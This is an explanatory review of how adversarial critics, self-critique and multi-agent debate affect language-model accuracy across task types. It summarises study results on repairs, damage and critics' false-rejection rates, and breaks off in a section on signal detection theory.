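# How adversarial critics affect the quality of language-model output on different kinds of task

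## Generators, critics and kinds of task

An adversarial critic is a second language model, or a second call to the same one, that challenges an answer before it becomes final. The model that wrote the answer reads the objections and either keeps its answer or revises it. Developers add this step because language models state wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and because it needs more computation but no new training. Researchers have tried it on arithmetic, exam questions, program code, messy spreadsheets, essays and fiction. It greatly improved the output in some trials and clearly worsened it in others, and researchers still disagree about why.

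Suppose a model is cleaning a table of Chicago houses and labels a construction year of 1066 as an error. A second model, told to find mistakes in the labels, objects that some houses are very old. The first model can then keep its label or change it to "not an error", the only other option. The clean version of the table has 1966 in that cell, so the original label was correct and changing it would make the output worse. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe a roughly similar system, built at Meta, in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*. In their system, the second model checks each proposal against the table and returns a verdict with its evidence.

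Suppose the first model instead writes a paragraph advertising the same house. The second model objects that the opening is dull and that the third sentence repeats the second, so the first model rewrites the paragraph. The new version may be livelier but may also have lost the detail about the roof. Readers can reasonably disagree about which version is better, and there is no correct version to settle the matter. The range of possible replies is also different, since the first model could have answered the objections with any text.

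The *generator* is the model that writes the first answer and revises it after criticism. The *critic* is the model or call that looks for faults in that answer, and it is *adversarial* if its instructions tell it to challenge the answer. In *self-critique*, the same model plays both parts; many papers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model receives no outside information. *Grounded critique* includes evidence that the generator can check, such as a test result or a passage from a source. In a *debate*, several models exchange arguments over one or more rounds before the procedure produces a final answer. In *majority vote*, also called self-consistency, the developer samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. Majority vote is an alternative to using a critic that spends extra computation in much the same way.

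### Right and wrong, before and after

When a task has a right answer, a round of critique can correct a wrong answer, spoil a right one, or leave either unchanged. Zhang (2026) counted how often each outcome occurred with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. The model answered 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset, then reconsidered each answer with no new information.

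| | Right after critique | Wrong after critique |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | stays right: 2,762 | damage: 159 |
| **Wrong before** | repair: 122 | stays wrong: 227 |

*Baseline accuracy*, the share of answers that are right before any critique, was 89.3%. After critique, the model *repaired* (corrected) 35% of its wrong answers and *damaged* (made wrong) 5.4% of its right ones. It had started with more than eight times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it damaged more answers than it repaired, and accuracy fell to 88.2%.

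The "stays wrong" cell combines two outcomes. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, separates cases where the generator repeats its wrong answer from cases where it switches to another wrong answer (a *miscorrection*). Miscorrection is impossible with a yes/no label, because changing a wrong label always gives the right one. A generator that accepts a sound objection to a label will therefore end up right, but if the objection is to a number, it still has to find the correct number. This is the simplest reason to expect the kind of task to matter.

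Damage from a critic usually takes two steps. The critic faults a correct answer, which is a *false rejection*, and the generator acts on the critique. *Uptake* is the rate at which the generator changes its answer because of a critique. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a case from competition mathematics in which the generator correctly answered 17 to a problem that involved counting circles. The critic invoked a theorem about nine points on one circle to argue that the count had to be smaller, and the generator changed its answer to 7.

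None of these counts applies directly to the paragraph about the house. For prose, researchers usually ask human readers or another model which version is better, or have a judge score each version against a list of criteria. A rewrite can then score higher than the original on one criterion and lower on another.

### Answer space and ease of checking

The *answer space* of a task is the set of outputs it allows. The table runs from the smallest to the largest.

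| Kind of task | What the generator may output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | one of two labels | Is this table cell an error? |
| Multiple choice | one of a few options | an exam question with answers A to D |
| Exact answer | any number or short phrase, with one correct | a school word problem |
| Itemised repair | a list of corrections, each right or wrong separately | new values for the faulty cells in a table |
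| Free text | any text, with many acceptable versions | a biography, a story, a research plan |

Ordering tasks from constrained to open takes more judgement than it may appear. Parmar and colleagues also rank their data-cleaning tasks this way, and they put filling in a missing value at the open end, although they score it by exact match with a single correct value. In the table above, it would sit in the middle. A task's position depends largely on whether one counts the outputs a model could produce or the outputs a marker would accept.

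The size of the answer space doesn't determine how hard an output is to check. The standard example is SAT, the problem of finding true/false values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true. With 50 variables there are about a thousand trillion candidate answers, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose SAT as a test of self-critique for this reason. They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. These questions have few possible answers, but a model without the relevant knowledge has no way to check its choice. Four of their five models got fewer than one in six of these questions right on the first attempt.

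How easy an output is to check also depends on what the checker has available. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a request to name a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players would help a checker, though many answers would still take work to confirm. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Hard-to-verify tasks differ from one another, since a check may be expensive or slow, or there may be no agreed standard to check against. A critic that can handle one of these difficulties may not be able to handle another.

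Even free text can become partly checkable if somebody writes down the standard. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attached about ten yes/no criteria to each of 1,000 problems, including university essay questions and questions from the California bar exam. Strong models improved very little when they revised alone, but came close to a perfect score within five turns when told which criteria they had missed, although the range of possible answers was the same in both conditions.

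### Early findings

Most later work copies or criticizes the loop introduced in *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, March 2023). One model writes an output, is asked for specific feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback, for up to four cycles. Madaan and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points.

The results behind that average vary widely by task. With GPT-4, the score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, and the share of programs successfully sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. In school mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. The gains in mathematics were small because the models had trouble detecting errors. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the gains rose above five points when an outside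 source identified wrong answers for the model.

The scores for open and closed tasks are hardly comparable, so they don't establish that open tasks gain while closed tasks stand still. The mathematics score counts solved problems, while the dialogue scores are the shares of comparisons in which judges preferred each kind of reply. Those two shares add up to 100, so the 49-point "gain" is the gap between refined and unrefined replies in a single comparison. Madaan and colleagues did test whether the loop wins merely by producing more text to choose from. Human judges still preferred the refined output when it was compared with four unrefined samples from ChatGPT.

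In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and updated its own, for two rounds. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that models argue in front of a human judge. The 2023 procedure had no judge, and its prompts asked the copies to use one another's answers as advice, so it was closer to a consultation than to an adversarial exchange.

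| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Multiple-choice exams, MMLU (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Facts in biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |

Debate performed best on every task tested, both closed questions and free text. In some cases all three copies began with wrong answers and still reached the right one, which a vote over their first answers could not have done. In other debates, the copies agreed with full confidence on something false. The samples were small, with 100 questions each for arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and error margins were around four points. The biography score measures agreement with a list of known facts, so it does not penalize invented claims that don't contradict the list.

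Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues re-examined this work in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found little of the benefit left in reasoning tasks. The most serious problem they found was that some earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a right answer was never revised. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Without access to the correct answers, it fell to 38.1% after one round of self-critique. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test are often loosely relevant, so a model told to find problems switches to one of them. GPT-4 did better but still fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K.

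They then reran the debate method of Du and colleagues on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Three copies of the model each answer once before the debate and once in each of its two rounds, which makes nine answers, but Du and colleagues had compared the result with a majority vote over only three answers. When the vote also used nine answers, it scored 88.2% and debate scored 83.0%.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of Self-Refine's successes on open-ended tasks, in which the model must write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt did not clearly ask for all of the words, but the feedback prompt did. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, and self-critique lowered that to 75.1%. They note, however, that models can often tell whether a reply is inappropriate even when they cannot find the error in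 a chain of reasoning, so self-critique may still work for style and safety.

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) challenged the negative result, attributing it to the wording of the prompts. Asked where one finds a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 chose "field". It switched to "tropical forest" when told to "find problems" with its answer, but not when neutrally asked to verify it. With neutral prompts and the randomness of the output set to zero, self-critique raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA in three of four set-ups, by about half a point at best. In the fourth, where the model answered without writing out its reasoning and then judged that answer before giving any reasons, accuracy fell by about as much. Most developers concluded that critics need outside help. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026),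 a survey, almost every new system now grounds its critique in some external signal, and papers on unaided self-critique have become rare.

More recent results conflict on which tasks benefit from critique. Parmar and colleagues found that an adversarial critic greatly improved the labelling of faulty cells in a table but left plans for cleaning the table no better or worse. They proposed that critique helps where the answer space is constrained and harms where it is open. Stav and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with self-critique reliably helping all five of their models on open-answer reasoning questions but only two on multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark. *LLM Review* (2026) reports better science-fiction writing after models criticised one another's drafts. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate raised scores by four points on hard multiple-choice questions and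 lowered them by one on hard school mathematics, although both have fixed answers. One of Parmar and colleagues' own results also contradicts their proposed rule, since the critic helped almost as much with proposing new values for faulty cells, which is generative work, as with labelling them.

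## Critique and debate procedures, step by step

Experiments that reach opposite conclusions about critique have often used different procedures under the same name. "Debate" may mean a critic checking entries against a table, three copies of a model comparing sums, or two models arguing in front of a judge. Most experiments use one of six procedures, which differ in what each model reads, what ends the exchange and who decides the final answer. The number of model calls, each consisting of one request and its reply, is a convenient measure of compute. It understates the compute used by long exchanges, because each later call processes the earlier text again.

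### Self-critique and revision

1. The generator reads the task and writes a draft.
2. The same model reads the task and the draft and writes a critique.
3. The same model reads the task, the draft and the critique and writes a new draft.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a stopping rule ends the loop. The last draft is the answer.

With *k* cycles this costs 1 + 2*k* calls: three for a single cycle, nine for the four cycles that Self-Refine allowed.

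The wording of step 2 can push the model to criticize a draft that has no flaws. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which deals with industrial uses, has the model name exactly three flaws so that it cannot simply approve the draft, but this means a flawless draft also receives three objections. In *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), the critique prompt asks which features a page design lacks and how to improve its existing features and layout. These questions presuppose that something needs changing, which is usually true of a page design but often false of an arithmetic answer.

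Most loops stop after a fixed number of cycles. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) argues that a fixed limit wastes rounds on easy inputs, may cut off hard ones, and lets the loop continue even when successive rounds produce the same text. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for reviewing and refining telescope proposals, stops when two successive drafts are nearly identical and the reviewer's score has stabilized, or after three iterations. It requires both similar drafts and a stable score because the generator sometimes responds to a review with only superficial edits. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), commercial systems settle on one or two passes.

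Extra cycles of critique and revision don't help if the critique repeats the misconception behind the draft. The revision may then just rephrase the error, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026).

### A generator with a separate critic

1. The generator reads the task and its materials, such as a table, and writes a set of proposals.
2. The critic reads the same materials and the proposals. For each proposal it returns "accept", "reject" or "revise", with evidence.
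3. The generator reads the verdicts and keeps, changes or withdraws each proposal.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the critic accepts everything or the rounds run out. The generator's last version is the answer.

Parmar and colleagues allow up to three rounds. If each round contains one critique and one revision, the procedure takes at most seven calls, including the initial answer, and only two if the critic accepts that answer immediately. The amount of text grows faster than the number of calls. When the task was to plan how to clean a table, Claude 4 Sonnet went from 3,281 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 14,056 per task, and DeepSeek R1 went from 7,997 to 58,637.

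Systems separate the critic from the generator in different ways. In *WinSyn* (2026), which produces test questions for business software, the critic has its own prompt and, where possible, its own model call. Other systems use a different model as the critic. WinSyn also uses an ordinary program, rather than the critic, to decide when to stop. The loop ends when the output passes the program's check or the rounds run out. This works only for tasks where a program can check the output.

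Developers can also hide the speakers' roles. Parmar and colleagues replace the labels "generator" and "critic" with neutral identifiers, because models tend to defer to a source they take to have authority. They also tried six wordings of the critic's instructions, including an order to "find errors and challenge every claim", a checklist, and a version that presents the critic as a collaborator. The wording affects how much the generator has to address: the adversarial critic raised 23.5 actionable points per task, while a critic told simply to verify facts raised 2.9. Developers can tell the generator to engage with every objection or only with those that cite specific data.

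Suppose a gardener wants a tree every five metres along a 60-metre path, with one at each end, and asks how many trees to buy. The generator divides 60 by 5 and answers 12. The critic returns "revise" and points out that a ten-metre path would need three trees, at 0, 5 and 10 metres, but the generator's method gives two. The generator changes its answer to 13 and the critic accepts, which makes four calls in total. If the generator had started with 13 and the critic had insisted that 60 divided by 5 is 12, the same four calls could have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

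### Peer debate with a closing vote

In peer debate, the models, usually called agents, read one another's answers, and none has the job of critic. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formalize the method of Du and colleagues in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. Let *q* be the question, *N* the number of agents, *T* the number of debate rounds, and Mᵢ the model behind agent *i*. Agent *i*'s answer and reasoning in round *t* are gᵢ(t).

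1. In round 0 each agent sees only the question: gᵢ(0) = Mᵢ(q).
2. In each round *t* from 1 to *T*, each agent sees the question, its own previous answer and the other agents' previous answers: gᵢ(t) = Mᵢ(q, gᵢ(t−1), {gⱼ(t−1) : j ≠ i}).
3. After round *T*, a program picks the most common answer among g₁(T), …, g_N(T).

With *N* agents and *T* debate rounds, the procedure takes *N*(*T* + 1) calls, so three agents and two rounds take nine. Summarising answers that are too long to pass on in full takes further calls.

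All agents in a round write at the same time, so each one responds to what the others thought a round ago. The tree question, again with invented answers, shows the effect:

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Agent B | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Agent C | 12 | 13 | 13 |

A vote after round 0 would return 12. In round 1, A and C read B's reasoning and switch to 13, while B, outnumbered, switches to 12. In round 2, B reads two answers of 13 and switches back, so the vote is unanimous for 13, the correct answer. If A and C had kept to 12 in round 1, B might well have stayed at 12 too, and all three would have agreed on the wrong answer.

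The agents can be copies of one model or different models. Wynn and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini with two weaker models, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, had each agent draw its model at random from a set. They also compared five published debate methods, which share a name and differ in most other respects:

| Method | Roles | Who decides | Rounds |
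|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds (Du and colleagues) | none | majority vote | fixed |
| Multi-Persona | one agent for, one against | a judge model | may stop early |
| Exchange-of-Thought | fixed personalities | majority vote, with confidence ratings | may stop early |
| ChatEval | fixed personas | majority vote | may stop early |
| AgentVerse | chosen during the run | a judge model | may stop early |

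To compare the methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the number of rounds so that each used about six model calls, a convention in this literature. Six calls are enough for three agents and one round of debate.

### Voting or consensus

A debate also needs a rule for turning several answers into one. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such rules, holding everything else fixed. The agents were copies of Llama 3, in 8B and 70B versions. Three agents with automatically generated expert personas spoke in turn, and each had only the last two turns in memory.

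Under the three consensus rules, each agent states whether it agrees with the previous message, and the debate ends once more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agree. Under the four voting rules, the agents talk for three turns and then vote. Depending on the rule, each agent casts one vote, ranks the answers, divides a fixed number of points among them, or approves as many as it likes. If the vote is tied, the agents talk for another turn and vote again. If there is still no decision after the fifth turn, the first agent's answer is used.

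Under approval voting, 59% of debates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, reached no decision because the agents tended to approve everything. Debates took 1.42 rounds on average under consensus rules and 3.38 under voting rules, but the voting rules forbid a decision before the third turn. On MMLU, 80% of debates under simple majority consensus ended in the first turn, which suggests that with agents this agreeable, a consensus rule often does little more than confirm the first draft.

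Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions, where it led by 2.8 points on average with the small model, and voting for reasoning, where voting led by 13.2. The larger model supports much less of that advice. Scores are percentages, averaged over the rules of each kind, with approval voting left out:

| Dataset | Vote, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Vote, 70B | Consensus, 70B | One agent, 70B |
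|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

The single agent in the last column reasons step by step before it answers. The largest gap, on the murder mysteries, disappears with the 70B model. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the small model failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules, so the gap had little to do with how groups decide. Only voting's advantage in reading comprehension is clear at both model sizes. With the larger model, debate beat the single agent on just two of the six datasets.

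They then varied the number of agents and rounds on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several unstated steps to answer. With three agents and simple voting, accuracy drifted slightly downwards as the number of rounds before the vote rose from one to ten. With three rounds, accuracy drifted slightly upwards as the number of agents rose from one to ten. Ten agents for three rounds and three agents for ten rounds both produce thirty messages, so the difference doesn't come from extra computation. The evidence is thin, because both trends are straight lines fitted to noisy results from one dataset under one voting rule, and accuracy jumped abruptly between the ninth and tenth rounds.

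Researchers tested whether a last challenge could undo the harm of long debates by asking agents to accept or dispute the final answer. Agents who could read the discussion disputed its result 10% less often overall and 60% less often on StrategyQA. When agents disputed an answer, the replacement was no better on average, and on the reasoning tasks it was worse in 3% of cases.

Changing what each agent reads helped more. By default, the first agent drafts an answer and the others respond to it. When every agent had to write its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points. When agents also stopped conversing and saw only the solutions from the previous turn, it rose by 7.4 points. This last arrangement is close to the simultaneous procedure of Du and colleagues, so part of the apparent gain over "debate" is a gain over debating in sequence. Instructing the agents to be critical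 added 1.1 points, which Kaesberg and colleagues do not consider reliable. That instruction made the final answers as varied as the 7.4-point arrangement did, so variety alone cannot explain the larger gain.

### A reviewer in a pipeline, or open discussion

*Precise but Uncoupled* compares two ways of organising criticism among agents that all run on the same model. The first is a pipeline of specialists:

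1. A planner reads the problem, any earlier plan and any advice from earlier rounds, and writes a plan without an answer.
2. An executor reads the problem, the plan and the advice, and writes one candidate answer.
3. A reviewer reads the problem, the plan and the candidate. It writes a diagnosis and a suggested fix, then sends the work back to the planner, sends it back to the executor, or agrees.
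4. After agreement, or after two rounds, the pipeline submits a candidate.

The second is a discussion among three equals:

1. All three agents report how confident they are, and the procedure picks one of them to speak to the group. This repeats for up to four rounds.
2. Once the group has a candidate answer, everyone sees it, and each agent approves, rejects or revises it, for up to two rounds.
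3. The group submits the candidate only if all three approve.

In the pipeline, the executor receives the critique in a separate advice field and can leave its answer unchanged. In the discussion, the critique is part of the transcript that everyone reads, and a single objection can hold up submission. Which design solved more problems depended on the model, but with both models tested, the agents acted on sound criticism far more often in the discussion.

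Both are expensive. The first column below shows average token use on all 4,181 competition problems with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the second shows average calls on a sample of 835 with Google's Gemma 3:

| Procedure | Tokens per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 18,385 | 2.6 |
| One agent with retries | 48,123 | 6.9 |
| Pipeline with reviewer | 400,351 | 22.8 |
| Open discussion | 616,499 | 130.1 |

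All these figures except the single attempt's cover up to three submissions per problem. A grader with the correct answer reports each failure and gives a hint. A developer without an answer key could not run those retries, so the score on the first submission is the better guide to ordinary use.

### Blind peer review

In blind peer review, each agent gets outside criticism without copying from its critics. *LLM Review* uses it for science-fiction stories of about 300 words:

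1. Each of three agents, with a fixed persona such as "Humanistic Writer" or "Futuristic Writer", writes a story from the same prompt.
2. Each agent reads the other two drafts and writes specific feedback on matters such as originality and character.
3. Each agent revises its own story, using its draft and the feedback on it. It never sees how the others revised theirs.
4. The exchange runs for three rounds and leaves three separate stories. There is no vote, so a developer who needs one story still has to choose.

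"Blind" here refers to the revisions. Parmar and colleagues hide the critic's identity, which is a different measure, and a system could use either one alone. The reported cost is about nine times that of writing one story, which fits three agents each making one call per round for three rounds. Separate calls for reviewing and revising would cost more.

The procedure is an alternative to having a teacher model send feedback to all the writers, and to discussions in which the writers keep reading one another's latest drafts. Both of these tend to make the stories more alike. Convergence is useful when a task has one right answer, but *LLM Review* treats it as a defect in fiction.

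### Debate before a judge

The last procedure returns a verdict on an answer and leaves the answer itself alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, run it as follows, with a judge that is weaker than the two debaters:

1. A proposer reads the problem and writes a solution.
2. A critic reads the solution and commits itself to agreeing or disagreeing.
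3. The two write speeches at the same time, for two rounds. Each sees the speeches from earlier rounds only, and neither may change sides.
4. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the speeches, and rules the solution correct or incorrect.

The full procedure takes about seven calls: one for the solution, one for the critic's position, four for the speeches and one for the verdict. Without the speeches it takes three, and this shorter version did about as well. Since nobody revises the solution, a bad critique can make the judge reject a right answer but cannot change the answer itself. Elasky and colleagues want to use the verdict as a training signal for the proposer.

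Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues consider that setup an unfairly weak baseline, so their consultant defends its own solution and their critic may agree with it.

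Other versions assign two equally capable models to opposite answers and use a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) asks judges what they believe about the topic before the debate, so that what they already knew does not count as an effect of the arguments. In some experiments the debaters can read a passage that the judge cannot, so debate may help simply because the debaters quote it.

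Debaters can also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and give the judge a consensus to verify. This helped the weakest judge, but stronger judges did slightly better with an adversarial debate.

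## How well critics tell right answers from wrong ones

A critic can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, so measuring its accuracy takes two rates. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects. A critic's verdicts are informative only if its detection rate is higher than its false rejection rate. A critic that rejects every answer scores 100% on both, and one that tosses a coin scores 50% on both, so neither critic's verdicts help identify which answers are wrong.

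Ranking critics by detection rate alone can put a worse critic above a better one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on correct and falsified definitions. GPT-5.2, run without its reasoning mode, had the highest detection rate, rejecting 96.2% of the falsified definitions, but it also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 63% of the falsified definitions but accepted about three quarters of the correct ones, while every other model accepted fewer than half. Opus was therefore much better than GPT-5.2 at telling correct definitions from false ones.

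A low false rejection rate matters most when few answers are wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for made-up citations, takes 2% as a realistic share of such citations at a publication venue. If a tool checks 1,000 citations at that rate, catches all 20 fakes and flags 5% of the genuine ones, 49 of its 69 flags are false. Some small open-weight models flagged more than 95% of all the citations, so somebody would still have to check nearly every entry by hand.

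### Three critics on the same hundred answers

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Faizan Tanveer measured both rates and recorded what happened after each rejection. The generator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad problems once each and got 52 right. Three critics then judged the same 100 solutions, so luck in the first answers cannot explain the differences between the critics. Each critic saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. It returned "accept" or "reject" with a written critique, and the generator revised each rejected solution once.

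One critic was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, and another was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open-weight model from OpenAI. The weakest was Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems.

| | Self-critique | Critic from another family | Weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
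| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Answer unchanged after rejection | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-critique caught the most errors, but its gain of six points could easily be chance (p = 0.146). The critic from another model family caught far fewer errors but gained twelve points (p = 0.0005). It was right in 27 of its 28 rejections, while self-critique was right in 41 of 59. The firmest result is that self-critique rejected 17 right answers that the other critic accepted, while the reverse never happened. Self-critique did little damage only because the generator kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. It changed the other three right answers to wrong ones.

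The weak critic accepted almost everything, and often just restated the solution in fluent prose. It praised one solution for calculating an area correctly and reaching the answer 6. The correct answer was 133. Using the critic doubled the number of tokens per problem and changed no final answers.

The title also says that a critic's ability does not determine how well the generator repairs its answers, but the evidence for this is thin. When the generator changed its answer, it reached the right one in 9 of 35 cases (26%) after self-critique and in 12 of 24 (50%) after criticism from the other family. The samples are too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference (p = 0.096). The difference in final accuracy between these two critics is not significant either (p = 0.238).

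Tanveer calls the work a pilot. It used one generator, one round of revision and one prompt for the critics, and it covered only problems with numerical answers. To stay within a provider's usage limit, he showed the critics only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they sometimes judged an argument without seeing its beginning. Even so, 16% of the reviews from gpt-oss-20b were unusable, and he counted them as acceptances. He points out that this can only have lowered the critic's detection rate. It could also have hidden some false rejections, so the true false-rejection rate may be higher than the reported 2%. Because he tested only one critic from each model family, he cannot tell whether gpt-oss-20b did well because it was a different model or because it was better at judging these solutions.

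### The same model or a different one

Unlike Tanveer's self-critic, which rejected too much, other self-critics accept too much. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and nearly half of all their verdicts were wrong.

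The models then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each critic was in general and how plausible each generator's errors were. Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time.

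Stronger models show a smaller difference. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 Korean-language items written by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Critics listed the faults they found, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors. The critics below saw only the item, without the request that had produced it:

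| Critic | Planted errors found (%) | Findings that matched a planted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 27.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9 | 34.2 |

No other model differed significantly from Opus on a score that combines the two columns. The right-hand column understates every critic's performance, because critics got no credit for finding genuine faults that nobody had planted. Asking Opus for a second review in the same session was the only arrangement that scored significantly below a single review in a new session.

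The case for using a different model is stronger when there are two reviews. In some of the better runs, one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Opus found 64. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found between 30% and 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a good critic. Song also found that two runs of one model shared 52–62% of their findings, while runs of different models shared 37–46%, which suggests variety helps somewhat.

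Using a different model as the critic also introduces errors from gaps in that model's knowledge. Such gaps caused about one in eleven of the false findings by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models, and most of those findings were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. The kind of material may also matter. Opus scored highest on code it had written, while all three outside models beat it on tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance.

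### Doubt in general and doubt about something

Telling a critic to be sceptical can achieve little, as a trial of devil's-advocate prompts shows. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had models assess a software system from data that was false in some trials and sound in others, then asked them to reconsider. One prompt named the suspected fault, and the other asked only whether any of the data might be unreliable. The table gives the percentage of 30 trials in which each model came to reject the data.

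| Model | General doubt, false data | General doubt, sound data | Named fault, data in the prompt | Named fault, data fetched with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.7 | 96.7 | 43.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 100 |

After a general prompt that expressed doubt without naming a fault, each model rejected sound data exactly as often as false data, so the prompt did not help them tell the two apart. Detection rates alone can hide this. When the data was in the prompt, GPT-5-mini and Gemini each caught more than twice as many cases of false data after general doubt as after a prompt that named a fault.

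Asking the models about a specific fault worked very well when they fetched the data themselves. Those figures are only detection rates, so they do not show how often the same question would make a model reject sound data. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues add that the data tool gave the same reply to every query, which may have led the models to doubt the data. The method also requires someone to know in advance what might be wrong.

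Asking a critic to explain its verdict can make it reject more correct work, much as asking it to be doubtful can. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if code met a written requirement, using a correct and a faulty version for each of more than 700 tasks. Some prompts asked only for a yes or no, others also for an explanation, and the longest for an explanation and corrected code. The models rejected more of the correct code when the prompts were more detailed. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) had found the same, and suggested that requiring a fix biases the model towards finding a fault. Its remedy was to stop requiring a fix and have the model list what the code should do before judging it. Most critique loops still require an explanation and a suggestion,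 because the generator needs them to revise its work.

### Ability and readiness to reject

A critic that rejects more answers may have become better at spotting errors or merely more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates the two. If *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false rejection rate, then

- sensitivity: *d′* = z(*D*) − z(*F*)
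- criterion: *c* = −½ [z(*D*) + z(*F*)]

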